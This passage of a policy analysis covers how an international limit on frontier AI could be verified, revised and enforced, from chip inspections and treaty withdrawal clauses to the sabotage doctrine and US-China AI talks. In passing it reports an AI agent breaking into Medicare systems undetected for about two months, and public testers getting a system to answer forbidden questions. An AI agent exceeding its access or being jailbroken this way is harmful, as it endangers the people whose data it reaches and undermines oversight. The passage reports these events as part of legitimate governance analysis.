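Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Baker and colleagues argue that an inspection system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method it thinks inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% of those in secret ones, the chance of catching such a state is closer to 40%.

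Governments already use satellites, informants, intercepted communications and studies of electricity use to search for secret facilities. Scher and Thiergart think such searches might find data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips, but wouldn't rely on them to find smaller ones. Fifty thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than six hours, so a site well below that size could still break a low cap.

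The best protection against secret sites is to track chips from the moment they leave the factory. This wouldn't account for chips sold earlier, but those should matter less as they wear out and newer chips outperform them. An agreement might therefore be hardest to verify in its first few years, when the signatories also have the least reason to trust each other.

### Six layers of checks

No single check covers everything, so Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle detect every kind of large violation on its own. Their study, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews. The table gives their assessment as of July 2025.

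| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the programs and data they use | Basic versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new networking hardware |
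| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place | Needs development, as well as separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
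| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for evidence, with or without cooperation | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view. One such feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted information into a machine that will run only a program both have approved. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

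A state that controls the building, the power supply and perhaps the chip factory has many more ways to tamper with a chip than an ordinary hacker does. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

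Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But a rival's monitoring device might also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and strictly limit how much data each one can send. Even then, power readings give only an estimate of what a chip has done, so these methods work best when a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

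The other three layers depend on people. At least 287 people contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1,254 to an early version of Google's Gemini. A government that wanted to hide a project of that size would need many people to stay silent. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could read what their employer had told the inspectors and would regularly meet an inspector in person, which would make it harder for the employer to silence them. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over most of the work and a secret project needs only a few trusted people.

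If each of the six layers catches a violation 40% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that a violation escapes all six is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. The six layers together therefore catch about 95% of violations. If only the three layers that depend on people are available, together they catch about 78%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 30% of violations involve a secret site run by a small and loyal team, and that all six layers miss these. If each layer caught 57% of the remaining violations, it would still catch 40% of the total, but the six together would catch only about 70%. If all six always succeeded or failed together, they would catch 40%, the same as a single layer.

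The three layers that depend on people seem likely to fail together when few people know the secret, although Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". The layers can also support each other, because tampering with a chip's security features takes skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

Nobody knows whether 40% is a realistic figure for any layer. To find out, governments would have to hire experts to try to defeat the layers. Baker and colleagues recommend such trials, along with pilot projects and more funding. The main grants they identified were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, which is very little for technology that might have to withstand a great power's intelligence services.

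### Using physical access until the technology is ready

States that wanted an agreement soon would not have to wait for all this research. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can count existing chips and install cameras instead of waiting for chips that can prove their location. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start counting within a year, while sufficiently secure location-reporting chips were at least two years away.

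An intermediate option is to place a small, secure processor next to each existing AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to manufacture and install. An international body could later change what the processor checks, so governments could start building it before agreeing on the details of a limit.

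Foreign inspectors can make up for missing technology only if a government allows them near its chips. Iraq, Britain and both superpowers all resisted physical access at various times. Scher and Thiergart openly assume that governments are frightened enough to cooperate closely, as the United States did with its allies after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Some kinds of access, however, reveal much less than others. An inspector can count chips and check cables without seeing any code. A state could accept that kind of visit first and keep its models private until safer tests were available. It could also move its chips into fewer buildings, so that inspectors came near fewer of its secrets. Companies and universities could still use the chips remotely.

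States could also invite inspectors from a third country or an international agency. In theory, such inspectors could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were honest and that neither side had placed spies among them. An agency would probably also need help from national intelligence services, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned about nuclear violations from them.

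Military and intelligence sites would remain the hardest to inspect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise because Iran might have refused a deal that exposed its bases. Leaving out military data centres would be harder to defend in an AI agreement, because a government could put its most advanced AI project there.

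### Checking restrictions on research

Limits on research would be even harder to check. One reason, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is that researchers need so little equipment. One study found that researchers had developed about half the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

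Researchers have to test ideas at greater scale before relying on them, because many that work in a small test fail in a large model. These larger experiments leave more evidence. Inspectors could also interview the relatively few people able to do this work, and governments could offer rewards for information. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

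Scher lists 28 possible measures. For organisations that governments already know about, he favours automated tools that search code and AI conversations for banned research and alert a human inspector only when they find something suspicious. For secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He also suggests checking all training in large, monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better method using only a few chips. But it would probably need a large data centre to make full use of the method, and inspectors there might recognise it as new.

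They might also notice that a model was more capable than its declared training could explain. But predictions of a model's ability are too unreliable for a surprising score to prove anything on its own, though it could justify further questions.

Research restrictions could be useful even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher's rough guess is that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. If a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, training efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of tripling. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the people who continued might be the most capable or have a government's support.

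AI systems that can do research themselves would undermine much of this. Banned research would then need chips but hardly any human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. He therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and suggests that an agreement could restrict the training and spread of models that can do AI research.

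A government that can read researchers' code, search their homes and approve their publications to check compliance could also use those powers against political opponents or competitors. Scher acknowledges this risk, and it is one of the best arguments against restricting research at all. Chip inspections focus on a few large industrial sites, while research inspections focus on what particular people write and say. A democratic government might reasonably accept chip inspections and refuse most research inspections.

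### What an alarm means

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of states cheat, and an inspection sets off an alarm for 80% of cheating states and 10% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 inspections, 50 would involve cheating states and produce 40 alarms, while 950 would involve compliant states and produce 95 alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would point to actual cheating.

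Adding more checks can make this problem worse. If each of the six independent layers catches 40% of cheats and falsely flags 10% of compliant states, the results depend on how many alarms inspectors require before accusing anyone.

| Inspectors accuse a state after | Cheats they catch | Compliant states they accuse | Chance that an accused state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alarm | 95% | 47% | 10% |
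| At least two alarms | 77% | 11% | 26% |
| At least three alarms | 46% | 1.6% | 60% |

If a single alarm is enough for an accusation, inspectors with the 95% detection rate would also accuse almost half of all compliant states. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that frequent ones make agreements harder to sustain. A compliant state with a 10% chance of a false alarm each year has a 65% chance of at least one within ten years. If every alarm led to punishment, the state would have little reason to join an agreement.

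A state that receives an alarm with a 30% chance of being right should investigate before it punishes anyone. In the earlier example, a second, independent inspection of the same accuracy would raise the probability of cheating to about 77% if it also set off an alarm, and lower it to about 9% if it didn't. The second inspection should use a different method, because an unusual but legal job that caused a false alarm on a power meter once will probably do so again.

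Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses. The suspicious state could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspected site, demand more intrusive checks there, ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips, and finally impose limited penalties. At a 30% probability of cheating, a temporary shutdown makes sense if an uninterrupted violation would do at least 2.4 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. Many governments would readily conclude that a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system meets that threshold. Abandoning the whole agreement on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

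Two governments can draw different conclusions from the same alarm. One that put the chance of cheating at 50% before the alarm should raise it to 89%, while one that started at 5% should raise it to 30%. States could reduce such disputes by testing their methods together before the agreement takes effect, so that everyone knows how often each method gives a false alarm, though they would still disagree about how much to trust each other.

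If the suspected state refuses a further inspection, an agreement could reasonably treat the refusal as a breach of its procedures. Iraq's refusals show why it isn't proof of a banned project, though other states will be tempted to see it that way. Inspectors should first offer a less revealing way to settle the question, such as a visit by a third country or a test that gives only a yes or no answer.

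A state that accuses another of a violation may have secrets to protect too. If its suspicion comes from an informant, publishing the evidence could expose that person and make the next violation harder to find. The state might then have to ask others to trust a claim they can't check, or use its private information to tell inspectors where to look.

Sceptics of arms control worry more about governments that ignore alarms. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. A reluctant government could easily use a 30% chance of cheating as an excuse to do nothing. States could make this less likely by agreeing in advance that any alarm triggers a second inspection within a fixed number of days. No government would then have to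 accuse a rival of cheating just to get more evidence.

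## Revising, leaving and enforcing the limits

Inspectors can check whether a state is complying with a limit, but not whether the limit is still set at the right level. Governments that sign an agreement before anyone knows what level of capability is dangerous will learn a lot afterwards. Researchers might find a reliable way to control more capable systems, or an accident might show that systems below the limit are already too dangerous. A country outside the agreement might catch up. If the agreement has no procedure for revising the limit, a government that objects to it can only accept it, violate it or leave the agreement.

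Without a revision procedure agreed at the start, members could still renegotiate the limit, but any member could block a change that would hurt its interests. Having one also makes it easier for sceptical governments to sign, since they can expect the limit to loosen if the danger turns out to be small. But companies and governments that never liked the limit will try to use the same procedure to get rid of it.

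### How earlier treaties end

Most international agreements offer some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) analyses a random sample of agreements, of which 70% let members withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a commitment for a while without leaving. Thirteen agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, presents such clauses as deliberate. States that fear uncertain outcomes usually keep the option to renegotiate, suspend commitments or leave.

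Finke searched nine arms-control and environmental treaties for conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose, and found none. The treaties mainly set out how a member can leave while the problem remains unsolved.

| Treaty | When a member may leave | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | From the end of 1936, for any reason | 2 years | Japan |
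| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | After "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests | 6 months | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | After such events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | From three years after the agreement took effect | 1 year | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | After such events, but not during a war it is fighting | 1 year | Nobody |

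Some treaties also had end dates. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, START, was to last 15 years, with five-year extensions. Its successor, New START, lasted ten years plus one five-year extension. Neither treaty's end date depended on whether the danger of nuclear war had fallen. Governments could accept that because a country loses little by going without extra warheads for another five years. A country that goes without better AI may lose more every year, so its government will want to know what would end the limit.

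### Four tests for loosening a limit

Finke calls a condition that raises the limit a relaxation condition. He has in mind a compute cap that members would raise in steps as they met a series of conditions, and he proposes four tests for judging each condition:

- Accuracy: members should be able to meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to meet it by any means and opponents of AI may try to stop them.
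- Verifiability: everyone should be able to agree on whether members have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about the risk should still have a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would give accuracy less weight. The table shows his grades for seven options.

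| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
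| Conditions that members set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

An agreement with no relaxation condition would be hard to leave. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention ending or withdrawal generally binds its members until all of them agree to end it. A state can cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, and Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But these grounds cover only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI limit today would foresee this one. States that want this exit should therefore write it into the agreement.

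A fixed time limit is the simplest option, but everyone would know when it expired. Developers could buy chips and design models in advance, then all start training the day it ended. Lobbyists would also know when to pressure governments that were deciding whether to renew it.

Members could instead loosen the limit if existing AI systems stopped causing harm. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke rates this criterion "medium" for accuracy, which seems too high. As he points out, anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. A year with few incidents would also be weak evidence that more powerful systems, not yet built, would be safe.

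"Progress in preparedness" covers research on controlling AI and society's ability to cope with its effects. It is the only option he grades high on accuracy, but somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. Members could ask a council of experts whether unrestricted development would now be safe. A government might reject the answer because it weighed the dangers differently, for instance if it cared most about unemployment while the council cared most about rogue AI. A council could more easily judge whether researchers had solved particular problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

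Even a specific test can mislead. In an exercise that Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours looking for a way to make an AI system give harmful answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. None succeeded. When members of the public tried, several succeeded within five days. If an agreement had required only that the system pass the first round, members would have loosened the limit because of a safeguard that the public could quickly defeat.

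### A five-year agreement with conditions to follow

Since nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends that members limit AI first and work out the conditions later. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research but did not require them to cut emissions. Binding cuts followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast for states to wait for binding limits, so in his version they would apply from the first day.

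The agreement would last five years. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. Members would have to accept the conditions. If they had not done so after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

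The plan is weakest if members can't agree on conditions. The agreement would end unless they extended it, so a government that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. If the limits instead stayed in place until members agreed on conditions, the most cautious government could keep them indefinitely. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of members could be enough, which would weaken both vetoes. But the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to that group.

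Meanwhile, a compute cap would become less restrictive as training became more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling annually, training would be 243 times as efficient after the five years. Developers could make these gains without meeting any condition, while members were still negotiating over when to raise the cap.

### How much notice a departing state should give

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement is well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the limit allows and starts to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre takes 12 months to build, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four. A member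 that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train by the time the fastest builder had finished.

This leaves no time for the members to notice the construction. If they discover it after two months and then give notice, the outsider can start training at the end of the fourth month, but the members must wait until the end of the sixth. They may still win because they have better methods or more chips, but the notice period makes them start two months after the outsider.

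The calculation also depends on how strict the limit is. The cap in Scher and colleagues' draft is so much lower that an outsider might already have enough chips to reach it within two weeks, so no reasonable notice period would be short enough. Members under such a low cap would have to stop outsiders from getting the chips or persuade them to join.

Four months is a fairly short notice period for leaving a treaty. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) studied 86 agreements, and four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly seven in ten require at least as much. The paper also found that states tend to set longer periods where members have an incentive to cheat, because a long wait makes it harder to leave suddenly and take advantage of the others. The temptation to cheat on an AI limit could be very strong, which suggests a period well above four months.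 Finke's scenario calls for a short one because he worries more about outsiders than about members.

States could set two notice periods for withdrawal. A member might be allowed to leave within weeks if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed the limit, but have to wait a year if it left for any other reason. The longer period would need some protection against abuse. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that the old notice still counted and that the withdrawal was immediate. Many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

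A longer notice period for withdrawal need not deter governments from signing. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though such agreements were rare. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before. Peacock and colleagues suggest that advisers trust familiar designs even when better ones exist. An AI agreement might therefore attract more signatures if it borrowed the "extraordinary events" clause from nuclear treaties, even though that clause has caused arguments.

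Members can also rule out withdrawal for the first few years. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, but the rules kept it in until November 2020, and it rejoined under a new president 107 days later. Three years is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress. The other members might want a ban on leaving for that long more than any other protection, but a government would need to be very confident in the limit before accepting such a ban.

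Notice periods restrain only governments that leave openly. A government that cheats gives no notice.

### When it helps not to know who will win

Governments may find it easier to agree on all these rules while they are unsure whom the rules will favour. The political scientist Oran Young calls this the "veil of uncertainty" in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), as part of a theory of how states bargain over institutions. A negotiator who doesn't know whether her country will be ahead or behind in ten years has reason to choose rules her country could tolerate in either position.

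A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose two states can either race or accept a limit that is worth 0 to each. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 15. If each state thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth −2.5 to each, so both accept the limit.

Five years later, one of the states believes its chance of winning has risen to 70%. Racing is now worth 2.5 to it, so it wants to leave, even though it has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. In this example, a state leaves once it puts its chance of winning above 60%. If sanctions reduced the payoff from leaving by 5, it would stay until that chance passed 80%. An agreement made behind a veil of uncertainty may therefore need penalties to survive once states have a clearer idea of their chances of winning.

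Members could also learn whom the agreement's institutions favour. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) considers agreements whose terms are unclear in some situations, so whoever settles disputes must use judgement. As decisions accumulate, a party may discover that they tend to go against it and decide to leave. An AI agreement would produce many such decisions because tests of borderline systems are imprecise.

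A government might see bias where there was none. Suppose a fair panel blocks eight training runs, each equally likely to be American or Chinese. There is about a 29% chance that at least six will come from the same country. If that happens, that country's government will probably complain.

Governments already have some idea of where they stand relative to each other in AI. American models are thought to be several months ahead of Chinese ones, so the two governments would not negotiate as equals who might each end up ahead or behind. Their longer-term positions are still uncertain, since nobody knows whether the present leader will be the first to reach superintelligence or whether its companies will control what they build.

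Uncertainty can also make agreement harder. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) points out that states may worry that complying will weaken their position if the agreement later fails. A government that closed its frontier laboratories might lose its best researchers, and then have to accept whatever terms a better-prepared rival offered. It can't know in advance how much it would lose, so it may agree only to shallow commitments.

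*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper on trade policy, models countries that want an agreement because they are uncertain about future domestic politics. The same uncertainty means that one of them might break the agreement, so they do best to cooperate less deeply at the start, and never fully. A modest trade agreement is still useful, but a modest limit on AI could be useless if it were set above the level at which capabilities become dangerous.

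### Tightening and lifting the limits in stages

Scher and colleagues also expect governments to start modestly, although they want to end with a strict ban. They propose that states begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add stronger commitments as political support grows, until the full agreement is in force. Arms control has often developed this way, and states could take the first steps without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The disadvantage is delay, because chips would keep spreading during the early stages.

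An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing it, so that it can adapt quickly. Other countries might object that two governments would decide when everyone else could have better AI. A larger council would be fairer but would probably respond more slowly to new evidence.

They leave the details of lifting the limits open, but suggest four possible conditions:

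- Researchers have a record, lasting years, of solving problems in making AI systems do what people intend.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- An international project, under global monitoring, develops AI with due caution.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and international stability. Each sounds sensible, but together they could keep the limits in place for a very long time. If members had an 80% chance of meeting each of the original four conditions within ten years, and the chances were independent, they would have a 41% chance of meeting all four. Adding three more conditions with the same odds would lower that to 21%.

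Scher and colleagues would accept a long wait, because they think a halt might have to last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but not enough. A government could more easily agree to Finke's five-year term, because it would not have to trust that anyone would ever declare the conditions met. But the term would worry a government that expected to need the limits after it ended.

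### Sanctions and export controls

The states that most need restraining may not be members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but ignored everyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore restrict exports of AI chips, and the means to make them, to states outside the agreement. It would offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions or visa bans on states that resisted joining.

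Export controls can work because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. But the controls don't affect chips a country already has, and they give it a reason to build its own chip industry. A government that has spent years trying to escape another country's controls, as China has with American ones, may also doubt that new controls are meant only to enforce a treaty.

Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt an economy, while a country that already has the chips might finish a forbidden training run in weeks. Its breakout time, the time between openly abandoning the limit and building a dangerous system, would then be too short for sanctions to matter, except as a threat beforehand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided against this because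 people would lose the AI they already use.

No coalition could easily punish the United States or China. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, almost half of economic and human-rights agreements contain formal punishments, but far fewer security agreements do. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with others, so a government might stop caring about its reputation if it expected superintelligence to make the country self-sufficient.

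Members could instead give each other physical control over their computing, through hardware that stops training unless all of them supply a digital key. This would make punishment immediate, but it would also let any member shut down another's data centres in an unrelated quarrel. The hardware does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

### The threat of sabotage

If all this failed, Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a project by other means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the threat of such disruption central to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Under what the three authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which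 nuclear powers avoid a first strike because they fear retaliation.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project first, for example with a cyberattack. Since the state can foresee this, the threat alone may make it hold back.

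The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, while one that sabotages an AI project has to act before the harm, on evidence about research that its rival is trying to hide. The table lists what the sabotaging country would need to know.

| What the threatening state must know | What happens if it doesn't |
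|---|---|
| That the project exists and where its computers are | It has nothing to attack |
| Whether the project is a bid for dominance or an ordinary product | It attacks harmless work or ignores a real threat |
| How close the project is to success | It acts after the developers have copied the finished model elsewhere |
| Whether its sabotage has worked | It stops too early or attacks more than it needs to |

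The rival must also believe that the threatening state knows these things. It has to understand which work would provoke an attack and trust that it will be left alone if it avoids that work. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a successful bid for dominance, and sabotage that stopped the bid would leave it 5 worse off than if it had not tried. The state will go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. To stop the project, a rival must find it, recognise it, act in time and disable it. If the rival has an 80% chance at each step, sabotage succeeds only 41% of the time, which is too low to deter the state. The chance at each step would have to be just over 90% for the threat of sabotage to work.

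A state that fears sabotage can make it less likely to succeed by hiding its computers, spreading them over many sites or putting them underground. It can also hurry, so that its rivals have less time to respond. Threatening sabotage to slow the race could therefore make it faster and more secretive.

### What a mistake would cost

A frightened government may not wait for good evidence. Suppose it would lose 10 if a rival's bid succeeded, and a cyberattack would stop the bid 80% of the time. If it expects to lose 1 through retaliation, attacking is worthwhile whenever it sees more than a 12.5% chance that the project is a real bid. If it attacked each time the chance was only just above that level, about seven in eight of its attacks would hit projects that weren't real bids. If it had to use missiles, with the same chance of success but an expected loss of 5, it would need to be at least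 62.5% sure. States would therefore use deniable sabotage that risks little retaliation most readily and on the weakest evidence.

A country attacked by mistake would see a foreign government wrecking an ordinary company's data centre, and might retaliate or assume that a wider attack was coming. A government that expected sabotage might also blame a rival for its own engineers' error, since large AI projects often fail for ordinary technical reasons.

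Critics have raised several of these problems. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, lists objections from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough, and they think it is unclear what would trigger an attack. They also fear escalation and think the comparison with nuclear deterrence does not hold.

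*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone recommends it, and governments can only choose whether to make it more stable. Supporters add that deterrence could prepare the way for cooperation and verification.

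The first part of this reply is convincing. A nuclear power that believed it was about to lose its independence would surely consider sabotage. But it might still fail to deter anyone, for the reasons in the table. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 although Japan and the United States each knew that the other might fight, so a realistic prospect of attack doesn't guarantee restraint. The critics still have to explain what else would stop a great power that had decided to ignore sanctions.

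Inspections could make the threat of attack more reliable, because a state that knew what its rival was building would attack fewer harmless projects and miss fewer dangerous ones. But a saboteur could also use the inspectors' list of chip locations, and honest governments would have even more reason to refuse inspections if suspected violations were punished by attacking the sites they had declared. Members could reduce this fear by agreeing that nobody may use force against a declared site while inspectors still have access to it. Opening data centres to inspectors would then be safer than hiding them, as long as rivals kept that promise.

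## What the United States, China and others have agreed, and why limits have not followed

The United States and China are a long way from letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. By late November 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about incidents and, less formally, to keep people involved in some military decisions. They had not agreed to limit what AI systems can do, and neither government was publicly asking for one.

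### What the two governments have put in writing

In November 2023, the United States and China recognised that they needed formal talks about AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

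Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments announced that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow rule covers only how AI is used. It would stop a government from letting an AI system order a launch, but the system could still detect a supposed attack and rank the possible responses, leaving a president a few minutes to choose one. Neither side offered a way to check that the other was complying.

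Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue but did not mention a protocol. Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026), but the first session took place about four months after the summit and 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

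The main written agreement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ in only a few words.

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
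| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts are so similar that officials probably drafted them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). An American official could therefore take a proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, as a proposal to ban all AI, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition first.

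Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The company whose agent caused the Medicare breach did not know about it for almost two months. If an American company's agent had broken into a Chinese server and gone unnoticed for as long, Washington could not have warned Beijing during that time. The channel will work much better if each government also requires its own companies to look for such incidents and report them.

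The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead both, and they held the first session on AI in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The AI talks therefore have senior leaders who meet often and can speak to their presidents, but a fight over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

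Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He made no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). The exchange on testing is the agenda item closest to groundwork for a capability limit. Two governments that measure models in the same way could later agree on a score that no model may exceed, though they could also compare methods for years without agreeing on one.

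### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the commitment in three different ways, all of which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

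- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

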